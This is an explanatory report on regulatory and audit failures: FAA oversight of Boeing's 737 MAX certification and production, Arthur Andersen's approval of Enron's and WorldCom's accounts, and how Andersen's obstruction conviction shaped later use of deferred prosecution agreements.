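The FAA has also kept more of the important work for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and cockpit alerts. The review took almost a decade, compared with five years for the MAX 8, the first model in the family. That year the FAA also approved the largest model, the 737-10, which has what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Both approvals are too recent to judge from the aircraft's safety records whether the closer scrutiny worked.

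### What did the door-plug accident show?

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed.

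This was a production failure. The approved design included the bolts, but Boeing built an aircraft that did not match it. The relevant approval was the airworthiness certificate, which each aircraft needs before delivery, according to Airways. The accident is therefore weak evidence of whether the 2020 reforms improved design approval.

In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and it had not returned that authority when the Alaska Airlines aircraft was approved. Federal inspectors, not Boeing's, were therefore responsible for the final approval. They did not catch the missing bolts, which were out of sight behind the cabin wall. The NTSB also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factory.

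The FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*) and to 47 in the summer of 2026.

### What authority does Boeing have now?

Boeing has kept its ODA throughout, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. The agency did withdraw Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

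The FAA based this decision on eight months of data in which Boeing's inspectors and its own had made similar findings about production quality. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than federal ones. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups, and the comparison could not reveal defects that both missed.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argues that government inspectors can now spend more time finding defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The door-plug accident supports this reasoning. An inspector who was in the factory while workers had the plug open would have been more likely to notice the missing paperwork than one who examined the finished aircraft.

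## Why did Arthur Andersen approve Enron's and WorldCom's accounts?

Arthur Andersen signed clean audit opinions for Enron and the telephone company WorldCom in years when both reported far more profit than they had earned. As an outside auditor with its own reputation to protect, Andersen ought to have been more detached than Boeing's authorised representatives, who judged their own employer's work.

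Andersen may have approved the accounts because it depended too much on these clients to refuse them, because they deceived it, or because it did the audits badly. Most of the evidence comes from investigations that the two companies' boards commissioned after the frauds came out. Andersen would not let its staff speak to either company's investigators, who saw only some of Andersen's papers. Enron's directors also had an interest in blaming their auditor, and one of Enron's three investigators had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, although he took no part in judging the board.

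### How a special-purpose entity keeps debt off the books

A special-purpose entity is a company or partnership created for one narrow purpose, such as owning a building and leasing it out. It usually borrows most of the money it needs. If the company that created it really owns and controls it, that company must consolidate the entity, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet.

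*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), from the inquiry for Enron's board, explains when a company could avoid this. An independent owner had to control the entity, invest an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout.

Suppose an energy company wants a power plant that costs $100 million. It sets up an entity, which borrows $97 million from a bank, and an outside investor puts in the other $3 million. If the investor controls the entity and could lose the $3 million, the company can leave the $97 million debt off its balance sheet. Now suppose the company quietly deposits $2 million with the investor as a guarantee. Only $1 million is still at risk, so the company must report the whole debt. An auditor therefore needs to know where the investor's money came from and whether anyone has promised to give it back.

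Enron had a strong reason to use such entities. It was buying businesses that would produce little cash for years, and its energy trading depended on a good credit rating. Reporting more debt would have threatened that rating.

### Chewco

Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly owned a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, Enron did not have to report JEDI's debts as its own. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership and agreed to buy out the pension fund's share of JEDI for $383 million. To keep JEDI off its balance sheet, Enron needed a new partner.

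Its finance staff created one and called it Chewco, after Chewbacca in *Star Wars*. Michael Kopper, who ran it, was an Enron employee reporting to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. They looked for outside investors and found none, so they put the money together from other sources:

- Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- The remaining $11.5 million, or 3% of the total, was supposed to be the outside investment.

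Kopper and an associate contributed only $125,000 of that last amount. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays, under documents that used the word "yield" instead of "interest" so that the bank could call the money a loan and Enron could call it equity. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also wanted security, and JEDI paid $6.6 million in cash into accounts pledged to the bank. That left at most $4.8 million at risk, about 1.25% of Chewco's capital.

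Chewco failed the test, which meant that JEDI failed too. Enron did not correct its accounts for this until November 2001, when it also corrected an error involving LJM1, one of two partnerships that Fastow managed while he was Enron's chief financial officer. The table gives the combined effect of both corrections in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Increase in debt |
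|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

Over the four years, Enron had to take back $508 million, or 19% of the net income it had reported.

Andersen reviewed Chewco in 1997 and billed $80,000 for the work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the firm knew $11.4 million had come from a large bank but did not know about the cash in the pledged accounts. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, makes the fullest case that Enron tricked its auditor. She cites testimony by Thomas Bauer, an Andersen partner, that he had asked for the documents on Chewco's formation. Ben Glisan, the Enron accountant responsible for the deal, replied that Enron did not have the documents and could not get them, because Chewco was an independent company with its own lawyers.

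Morrison began her career at Andersen and her husband was a partner there, but her argument about Chewco is a good one. Enron's law firm had drawn up the papers to form Chewco, and an Enron officer had signed the agreement about the pledged cash. If Bauer's account is right, Glisan misled him.

She also stresses that Andersen did not audit Chewco or Fastow's partnerships, and so had no right to see their books. This excuses Andersen less than she suggests, because it did audit Enron's accounts and had to judge whether Enron could leave Chewco out of them. An auditor that cannot get the documents it needs to judge this can refuse to approve the treatment. Andersen's papers also show that it knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco and had traced it in JEDI's records. The $6.6 million for the pledged accounts came out of that payment. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether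 Andersen's checks should have revealed this.

The LJM1 error is simpler. Berardino admitted that the firm had wrongly concluded in 1999 that an entity set up with LJM1 met the 3% test. Morrison says this error accounted for about a fifth of the restatement and attributes it to difficult valuation questions.

### The Raptors

Enron also owned stakes in young companies, many of them in technology, and had to report changes in the value of these stakes every quarter. In 2000 it set up four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect it against losses on these investments. LJM2, the other partnership that Fastow managed, put $30 million into each as the outside investor.

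A company normally hedges an investment by paying someone else to bear the loss. If Enron's stake in a start-up fell by $50 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $50 million, and Enron would record that as a gain that cancelled the loss. But Enron had supplied three of the Raptors with its own shares, or contracts to receive them, and they had little else to pay with. The fourth held shares in the company whose shares it was hedging. Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the insurance would fail if its share price fell at the same time as its investments.

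LJM2 did not bear much risk either. By an unwritten understanding, a Raptor would not begin hedging until LJM2 had received about $41 million. Enron paid the first Raptor $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's shares fell sharply, and the Raptor then passed $41 million to LJM2. On paper LJM2 still had $30 million invested, but it had already recovered that sum and made an $11 million profit. Fastow wrote to LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return was "not at risk" from the hedges.

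Enron also chose convenient dates. In September 2000 it agreed a hedge on its shares in Avici Systems, which were trading at about $95, but dated the contract 3 August, when the shares had hit their all-time high of $162.50. This let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses it had already incurred. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron picked that day. Enron seems to have used a single date partly for administrative reasons, because Andersen required it to recalculate the 3% test for each new date.

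From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, the Raptors turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

By then two of the four Raptors could not pay what they owed. Enron first had all four guarantee one another for 45 days, and in March 2001 it gave them contracts for over $800 million more of its stock. This reduced the loss it had to report that quarter from $504 million to $36.6 million. Share prices kept falling, and in September Enron closed the Raptors at a cost of $710 million before tax.

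Enron also had to reduce shareholders' equity (its assets minus its liabilities) by $1 billion to correct a basic accounting mistake. It had given the Raptors shares and stock contracts in return for promises to pay, and had counted those promises as an increase in equity. It should have deducted them from equity until it received the money. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved this treatment for the 2001 transactions, but Andersen apparently disputed that. Morrison points out that $828 million of the error fell in quarters that Andersen had not audited, and that the $172 million in the 2000 accounts was only about 1.5% of Enron's equity.

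### What Andersen knew about the Raptors

Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors, advised on the March 2001 rescue and worked on closing them. The firm charged about $1.3 million for this work. The accountants may not have heard about the unwritten understanding with LJM2, but Powers and colleagues had "no question" that they could understand the Raptors' essential features. Andersen knew, for instance, that Enron had transferred shares in an energy retailer to the third Raptor at $10.75 each, a week before the retailer's public offering at $21. Andersen accepted the price because Enron had sold a stake privately at that level a few months earlier.

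Some of Andersen's specialists disagreed with the Houston team that audited Enron. The team approved the 45-day guarantee, and recorded in a memo dated 28 December 2000 that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about it. In October 2001, days before Enron announced the losses, someone at Andersen amended the memo to state that the two partners had said the guarantee was not an acceptable way to avoid reporting the loss.

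One of the two versions of the memo is misleading. The amendment calls for caution because it protected the Chicago partners when trouble was close. But it also made the Houston team look much worse, and the team had little apparent reason to invent advice it had ignored. If the amended memo is accurate, Andersen had the right answer in time but signed accounts that contradicted it.

On 6 February 2001, an Andersen partner wrote up a conference call about whether to keep Enron as a client. Newspapers later focused on a remark that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. In the surrounding passage, which Morrison quotes, the partners had picked that figure "arbitrarily" and were asking whether such fees might make them look less independent. She is right that the remark does not express greed. But the partners also agreed that the amount did not trouble them as long as the kind of work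 was acceptable, and they kept the client.

According to the same memo, Andersen would probably not want to advise LJM because of possible conflicts of interest with Enron. Powers and colleagues write that another internal message that month suggested doubts about how Enron was describing to investors its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, the partner in charge of the audit told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures and would issue an unqualified opinion, but he apparently did not mention the doubts.

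Several of Enron's directors approved Fastow's partnerships partly because they believed Andersen would review the deals, according to the section on the board in the inquiry's report, reprinted in *Enron*, a reader for law students (Baird and Picker, 2002). In May 2000, Enron staff presented the first Raptor to the board's finance committee. Notes from the meeting state that it "does not transfer economic risk", although transferring risk is the purpose of a hedge. A chart listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk but also stated that Andersen had reviewed the transaction. Andersen had told the audit committee that day that transactions with related parties were a high priority because of their risks, but this general warning did not tell the directors that anything was wrong.

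### How WorldCom turned a cost into an asset

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. Like other telephone companies, it paid rivals to carry part of its customers' calls and data. These "line costs" were about half of its expenses. Investors tracked them as a share of revenue. WorldCom reported a steady 42%, while the true figure was usually above 50%.

If a company buys something that will be useful for years, such as a cable, it may record the spending as an asset and spread the cost over the cable's life. If it rents someone else's cable for a month, the rent is an ordinary expense, which it must deduct from profit straight away.

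Suppose a telephone company has revenue of $100 million in a quarter, line costs of $52 million and other costs of $50 million, so it loses $2 million. If it records $10 million of the line costs as an asset with a ten-year life, it deducts only $250,000 of that sum this quarter. It then reports a profit of $7.75 million and line costs of 42% of revenue, though it has paid out the same amount of cash. Next quarter it has to deduct another $250,000 on top of that quarter's line costs, so it must reclassify another $10 million to keep reporting a similar profit.

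WorldCom did this for five quarters in a row, from January 2001 to March 2002, and moved about $3.5 billion. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, the inquiry for WorldCom's board, calculated the effect on three of them, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Pre-tax result reported | Result without these entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2001 | 560 | Profit of 159 | Loss of 401 |
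| October to December 2001 | 841 | Profit of 401 | Loss of 440 |
| January to March 2002 | 818 | Profit of 240 | Loss of 578 |

Before that, WorldCom had lowered its reported line costs by releasing reserves, the money a business sets aside for bills it expects but has not yet received. A business can release what it turns out not to need, but in 1999 and 2000 WorldCom released about $3.3 billion, often without checking whether it would need the money. By the end of 2000 the reserves were almost empty. Together with smaller misstatements of revenue and other expenses, the two methods produced over $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

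Staff at headquarters made these entries in the weeks after a quarter ended, when they could see how far results had fallen short. On 17 April 2001, managers told their superiors that they could not cut line costs enough to meet the target for the quarter that ended in March. Three days later, an accountant reduced line costs in the ledger by $771 million, based on a one-page note. On 26 April, WorldCom announced line costs of 42% of revenue.

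Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, later defended the practice to the board. He argued that WorldCom had leased more capacity than it needed and should not have to record the cost as an expense until customers used that capacity. His paper had no calculations to support the amounts, which were far larger than the unused capacity managers had identified. Beresford and colleagues note that the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42%.

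### What Andersen did not check at WorldCom

Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew about the false assets. Sullivan and David Myers, who ran WorldCom's accounting, said that nobody had told Andersen about them. Andersen still had good reasons to look harder than it did.

Andersen's own software rated WorldCom a high-risk client. Its staff raised this to "maximum risk", the top category, because the telecoms market was unstable and WorldCom needed a high share price to pay for acquisitions. One partner wrote, "If this job is not maximum, none are." Andersen never told WorldCom's audit committee about the rating, and it does not seem to have tested the accounts more thoroughly because of it. Each year it judged the risk of fraud to be moderate at most.

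Andersen audited WorldCom mainly by looking for risks and asking whether the company had procedures to control them. Where the procedures seemed sound, it did little further testing, such as checking account balances against evidence. Other large firms used similar methods. The SEC's chief accountant had criticised this approach in 1999, pointing out that the managers responsible for a company's controls are the people best placed to commit fraud.

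WorldCom's managers repeatedly refused to let Andersen search the computerised general ledger, the main record of the company's transactions. An employee with access to the ledger found the false entries in about ten minutes in May 2002. Andersen accepted the refusals and, as far as the investigators could tell, did not report them to the audit committee. Meanwhile, WorldCom's top executives signed quarterly letters assuring Andersen that it had received all the financial records.

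WorldCom also controlled whom Andersen met, and its staff altered documents. Andersen regularly asked for a monthly revenue report, which included a schedule of amounts that did not come from any sales region. Headquarters put many of its questionable entries there. In the version for Andersen covering the third quarter of 2001, staff moved $211 million out of the schedule and spread it among the regions, which cut the schedule's total from $299 million to $88 million.

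An auditor could easily miss a change like that. But Andersen also left out some tests that did not depend on WorldCom's honesty:

- It checked capital spending by taking samples of authorised projects. The false assets did not belong to any project, so they could not appear in a sample. Comparing total spending with total authorisations might have exposed the gap.
- Its papers valued the construction projects completed in the first nine months of 2001 at $2.7 billion. A schedule from WorldCom gave $5.6 billion. Nothing in the papers suggests that anyone noticed the difference.
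- It did not test the reserves for international line costs that WorldCom managed from the United States, where managers had removed more than $1.2 billion.
- It used software to look for unusual changes between quarters. The fraud was designed to keep the figures steady, so a steady ratio in a collapsing market should have been the warning sign.

In June 2001 the audit team met to consider how WorldCom might falsify its accounts. The team listed improper recording of costs as assets, and late entries by headquarters, among the significant risks. WorldCom was doing both at the time. The team decided that both were unlikely and that its existing tests were adequate.

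In October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain warned Andersen's London staff that American managers had ordered them to release, without supporting documents, $33.6 million of reserves they thought they needed. The London auditors told Andersen's American team, which asked WorldCom's senior managers about it and apparently accepted their explanation.

### Did consulting fees compromise Andersen?

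In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The imbalance was greater at WorldCom, which from 1999 to 2001 paid Andersen $14.4 million for audits, including those that other countries required, and about $50 million for consulting, tax and legal support. Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee that the audit cost more than it charged, and called the difference a continuing "investment" in the client. It presumably expected to make up the loss through its other work.

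In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, argued that auditors could not be independent of companies that bought large amounts of consulting from them, and proposed tight restrictions. The large accounting firms opposed them, and Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to Levitt in support of Andersen. *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence* (Aronson, 2002), an article by a legal columnist, reports that Lay's letter praised Andersen's work on Enron's internal accounting procedures. That work was a reason to doubt Andersen's independence, because an auditor who has helped build a client's procedures will be reluctant to find fault with them. In November 2000 the SEC adopted a rule that let auditors go on selling most kinds of consulting but made companies publish what they paid for it.

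Andersen had also been in trouble before. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty to settle SEC charges over its 1993 to 1996 audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, without admitting or denying the findings. Waste Management had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, partly by assuming that its lorries and equipment would last longer and sell for more than was realistic. Andersen had found many of the errors. In 1993 it calculated $128 million of them and asked the company to correct its accounts. Managers refused, but Andersen approved the accounts anyway after agreeing a plan with them to write off the errors over up to ten years.

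Waste Management had capped Andersen's fee for auditing its headquarters but let it earn more from "special work". Between 1991 and 1997 the firm billed $7.5 million for those audits and $11.8 million for other services. Until 1997, every chief financial officer Waste Management had since going public was a former Andersen auditor. Andersen's audit work was good enough to find the $128 million problem, and nobody deceived the firm about it, but Andersen lacked the will to insist on a correction.

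### What do studies of many companies show?

One firm's failures cannot show whether consulting generally corrupts audits, but disclosures that the SEC began requiring in 2001 let researchers compare thousands of companies.

In *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied 3,074 companies. Those that bought relatively more non-audit work from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Their profits also depended more on unusual accounting estimates. Both can be signs that managers are adjusting the figures. But fast-growing companies may need more consulting and also have accounts that are harder to estimate. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) ran similar tests that allowed for differences in performance and found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised the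 auditors.

An auditor who doubts that a client can survive another year must warn investors, even though the warning can itself frighten off lenders. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined this decision at more than 1,100 companies in financial distress. Auditors who earned more from consulting for a client were no less likely to give the warning, and the size of the total fee made no difference either.

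*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared the fees paid to auditors from 1995 to 2000 by companies that later had to correct their accounts and by similar companies that did not. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial computer systems or doing internal audit work, two services that had worried regulators. Corrections were less common among companies that bought tax advice from their auditors and somewhat more common among companies, mainly large ones, that bought miscellaneous other services.

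The research therefore gives little support to the idea that consulting fees usually lead auditors to keep quiet about problems, though it is weaker evidence about extreme cases like Enron. Its measures are also indirect. A company corrects its accounts only if someone discovers the error, so if an auditor helped a client hide an error and nobody found it, the audit would count as a success.

### Dependence, deception or poor work?

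The best way to explain each approval is to establish what Andersen knew at the time. Deception can explain an approval only if the client hid a fact that mattered, and poor work can explain why the auditor did not find that fact. If the auditor had the facts and understood them, it more likely approved the accounts because it did not want to confront the client.

By that test, Enron probably did deceive Andersen about Chewco, although Andersen should have insisted on seeing the documents. At WorldCom, deception and poor work reinforced each other. Managers hid the ledger, but Andersen knew they were hiding it and could have objected without knowing what it contained.

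The Raptors are the strongest evidence that Andersen's dependence on Enron influenced its judgement. Andersen knew that Enron's own shares backed the hedges, and if the amended memo is right, two of its partners had rejected the guarantee. Andersen may still have made an honest mistake, because the rules on special-purpose entities were sparse and many people inside Enron admired the Raptors as clever accounting. But that explanation is less convincing if the team had been told that the guarantee was unacceptable.

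An auditor's dependence on a client need not have much to do with consulting. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing it, but the partners who handled the account had far more to lose. WorldCom was the largest client of Andersen's office in Jackson, Mississippi. Rejecting the Raptors would have meant telling Enron to abandon structures that Andersen's Houston team had helped design. An auditor with no consulting income can face the same problem if it advises a client on how to account for a deal and then has to judge the result.

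## What did Arthur Andersen's conviction change?

In June 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of one count of obstruction of justice, for persuading its employees to destroy documents that government investigators might want. The jury did not decide whether the firm's Enron audits were sound. The case still ended Andersen's business as an auditor, and it became the standard argument for settling with companies instead of convicting them.

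### How the shredding began

Andersen's written policy told staff to keep one central file of papers supporting an audit and to destroy the rest. It also told them to destroy nothing relevant if someone threatened litigation. An instruction to follow the policy could therefore mean destroying papers or keeping them, depending on whether trouble was coming. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) sets out what happened in the autumn of 2001:

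- **9 October:** Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, discussed Enron with colleagues. In her notes she called an SEC investigation "highly probable".
- **10 October:** Michael Odom, a senior partner, urged 89 employees at a training session to follow the policy. If they destroyed papers under it and someone sued the next day, he said, "that's great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable".
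- **12 October:** Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.
- **19 October:** Enron sent Andersen a copy of a letter in which the SEC disclosed its inquiry and asked for information.
- **23 October:** David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his team to comply with the policy. They began destroying paper and electronic files on a large scale.
- **8 November:** The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. The next day, Duncan's secretary told staff by email to stop shredding.

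Some colleagues had objected. On 26 October another partner saw Duncan shredding documents and told him it "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to do that. Five days later, Duncan began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of an Andersen forensic investigator, who warned him to keep documents.

Morrison, a former Andersen accountant who defends the firm's audits, argues that staff destroyed only duplicates of old memos, old magazines and requests for charitable donations, all before any subpoena. Nobody can now check that fully. But when Andersen disclosed the shredding and fired Duncan in January 2002, it said the scale of the destruction removed "any doubt" that staff had violated company policy (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Partners in Chicago and London had also destroyed files.

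### From indictment to verdict

Andersen tried to avoid a charge by offering to reform its management, accept an outside monitor and discipline those responsible. The talks failed, mainly because the Department of Justice insisted that the firm as a whole admit wrongdoing. A grand jury indicted Andersen on 7 March 2002, and prosecutors made the indictment public a week later.

At the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), a reporter asked Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, whether Arthur Andersen's destruction would be an appropriate consequence of the charge. Thompson replied that serious charges have serious consequences and nobody should be "too big or too important" to indict. He said the department had considered how serious and widespread the offence was, the firm's history and the need to deter others.

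Andersen later received the maximum sentence, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. The fine was trivial for a firm with $4 billion in annual American revenue. The greater danger was an SEC rule that barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies unless the agency granted a waiver, which it had not promised to do.

Duncan pleaded guilty and testified at the trial. The jury deliberated for seven days, declared itself deadlocked, and reached a guilty verdict after three more days. On 15 June, the day of the verdict, Andersen told the SEC that it would stop auditing public companies by the end of August.

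### Why the Supreme Court reversed the conviction

On 31 May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. The law made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. The court held that only people conscious of doing wrong could commit this crime, and that the trial judge had not told the jury so.

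The judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The usual definition of "corruptly" in that region's courts required dishonesty and an intention to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding. At the prosecutors' request, the judge dropped the dishonesty requirement and added the word "impede". That word also covers lawful conduct, such as a mother advising her son to use his right to silence.

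The instructions also let jurors convict without linking the shredding to any particular proceeding. The statute did not require a proceeding to be under way or about to start, but the justices ruled that a person who persuades others to destroy documents must have a particular proceeding in mind in which those documents might matter.

The court sent the case back for further proceedings and did not rule that the evidence was too weak. Temple's note about a "highly probable" SEC investigation could have helped prosecutors prove the required link between the shredding and a particular official proceeding. But a second conviction would have been far from certain, since the first jury had deadlocked before convicting, even under instructions that made it easy to convict.

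The justices did not rule on whether Andersen's audits were sound, because that question was not before them. In a footnote, they mentioned that Andersen's team had let Enron combine the results of the Raptors, the entities that supposedly hedged its investments. Andersen's own experts had called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules.

The ruling mattered less for later cases because Congress had already changed the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created new obstruction offences, including a general ban on shredding, and required auditors to keep audit papers for five years. The SEC had also become quicker to act. It normally investigates before it sues, but it sued WorldCom the day after the company disclosed its fraud, and it obtained a court order against destroying records. Brickey thinks the Andersen experience had made the agency more cautious.

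### Did the indictment destroy Andersen?

Client losses give some support to the view that the charge killed Andersen. From January to 6 March 2002, Andersen lost 31 of its roughly 2,300 public audit clients, compared with 23 in the same period a year earlier, according to AccessWDUN's *Blue-chip clients jumping ship at Andersen* (2002). Andersen had dropped ten of the 31. After the charge, the number of clients fell to 2,052, with 62 leaving in a single week, as Accountancy Age's *One-in-ten audit clients have left Andersen* reported. Two days after the verdict, the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture* (2002) put the number of lost clients at 722. By then Andersen's staff had shrunk from 26,000 to about 10,000.

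More than 90% of the departures came after 6 March, but clients were already leaving faster before the indictment became public. Delta Air Lines left after 53 years, as did Freddie Mac, Merck and FedEx after their own time as clients. Two days before the indictment was announced, Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who was trying to reform Andersen, called the departures "a run on the bank" in the Las Vegas Sun's *Reforms may be too late* (2002). Newspapers were by then reporting that a charge was likely, so some of these clients may have left because they expected the indictment.

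Brickey argues that Andersen's own failings brought it down. It had agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of the appliance maker Sunbeam and $217 million over the collapse of the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, and had contributed to a $220 million settlement with Waste Management's investors. Enron's investors were also suing. Even without an indictment, Andersen expected to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue. Two rival firms had ended merger talks because they feared inheriting its liabilities. Ten days after the verdict, WorldCom disclosed its fraud, which would have damaged Andersen even if prosecutors had not charged the firm.

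Morrison blames a rush to judgement by prosecutors, politicians and the press. Prosecutors did move fast, obtaining the indictment about two months after Andersen reported the shredding. But the trial judge found that Andersen itself had pressed the department to decide quickly.

Andersen would probably have shrunk a great deal, and might have had to sell itself, even without the charge, but the indictment seems to have turned a serious decline into a rapid collapse. An auditor is unusually vulnerable to a criminal charge because its clients need an opinion that the SEC will accept. A convicted manufacturer can often keep selling its products, but Andersen could not audit public companies without the SEC's permission.

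### How prosecutors came to rely on agreements

Prosecutors can punish a company without convicting it. A deferred prosecution agreement, like the one Boeing signed, typically requires the company to pay a penalty, cooperate and improve its internal controls before prosecutors drop the charge. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge as long as the company keeps its promises. A declination is a decision not to prosecute, though the company may have to give up its profits from the offence.

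In 1996, Andersen received a deferred prosecution agreement over its work for Colonial Realty, a property company that collapsed in a fraud. Andersen paid $10.3 million and did not have to admit wrongdoing. The prosecutor chose the agreement partly to protect innocent employees. Andersen had destroyed "extraneous" documents in that case too, and the agreement did not stop it from destroying documents again.

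These agreements were rare before Enron. In January 2003, Thompson told prosecutors in new guidance to put more weight on whether a company had genuinely cooperated. Prosecutors came to use the threat of charging a company to obtain evidence against its employees. Oesterle discusses this tactic as one of several changes in how prosecutors responded to the scandals.

In August 2005 prosecutors had to decide whether to prosecute KPMG, another large accounting firm, which admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. More than 80% of the clients that had left Andersen by the time of its conviction had gone to the four remaining large firms, including KPMG, and another collapse would have left only three. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor, and prosecutors deferred the charge, then dropped it in early 2007.

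The available counts of deferred and non-prosecution agreements cover different groups of companies, so they show only the rough trend. The early figures, from Corporate Crime Reporter's *Crime Without Conviction*, cover major corporations. The 2024 figures come from Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, and the 2025 figures from Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*.

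| Period | Agreements | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 11 | 1 |
| 2002–2005 | 23 | 6 |
| 2024 | 17 | 17 |
| 2025 | 8 | 8 |

The agreements have not replaced convictions altogether. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*, which also counts guilty pleas and declinations, found 74 cases in 2025, not dramatically different from earlier years. Guilty pleas made up about three-quarters of the total each year from 2022 to 2025, according to the firm's slides, *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026).

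In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division made leniency more certain for companies that report themselves. A company that does so, cooperates fully and fixes the problem is now guaranteed a declination if there are no aggravating circumstances, according to the law firm Cadwalader. Previously, it had only a presumption of one. Even a company that narrowly misses these conditions can receive a non-prosecution agreement without a monitor.

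### Do the agreements work?

The main argument for these agreements is that a conviction can ruin thousands of people who did nothing wrong, as happened to many of Andersen's 28,000 American partners and employees. An agreement also lets prosecutors require reforms and appoint a monitor to check them.

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the first claim with a database of convictions compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett, and found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business with the same stock exchange listing, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and four had failed for reasons unrelated to their convictions.

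Many of the guilty pleas also required compliance programmes, which weakens the argument that prosecutors need agreements to obtain reforms.

Markoff's study is good evidence that most large companies can survive a conviction, but it may understate the risk. Prosecutors who feared another Andersen would have offered deferred prosecution agreements to the most fragile companies, which would then not appear among the convictions. Andersen would not have appeared either, because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. Markoff would still keep these agreements for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and an audit firm is clearly one of them.

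Critics also object that the agreements deter too little. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 corporations as repeat offenders, 36 of which had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. This does not prove leniency caused the later offences, because a huge company has more employees who might break the law. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, calls the system "more carrots than sticks" and notes that even record fines seldom move a company's share price.

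Individuals often escape prosecution too. Garrett found that prosecutors charged officers or employees in only about a third of the cases that ended in agreements between 2001 and 2014. He later used a registry of corporate prosecutions kept by Duke University and the University of Virginia for *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020), which called for measures to keep enforcement from fluctuating.

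Courts offer little protection against a weak agreement. A non-prosecution agreement involves no charge, so no judge has to approve it. A deferred prosecution agreement goes before a judge, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016, in a case against the Dutch company Fokker Services, that the judge may not reject it for being too lenient.

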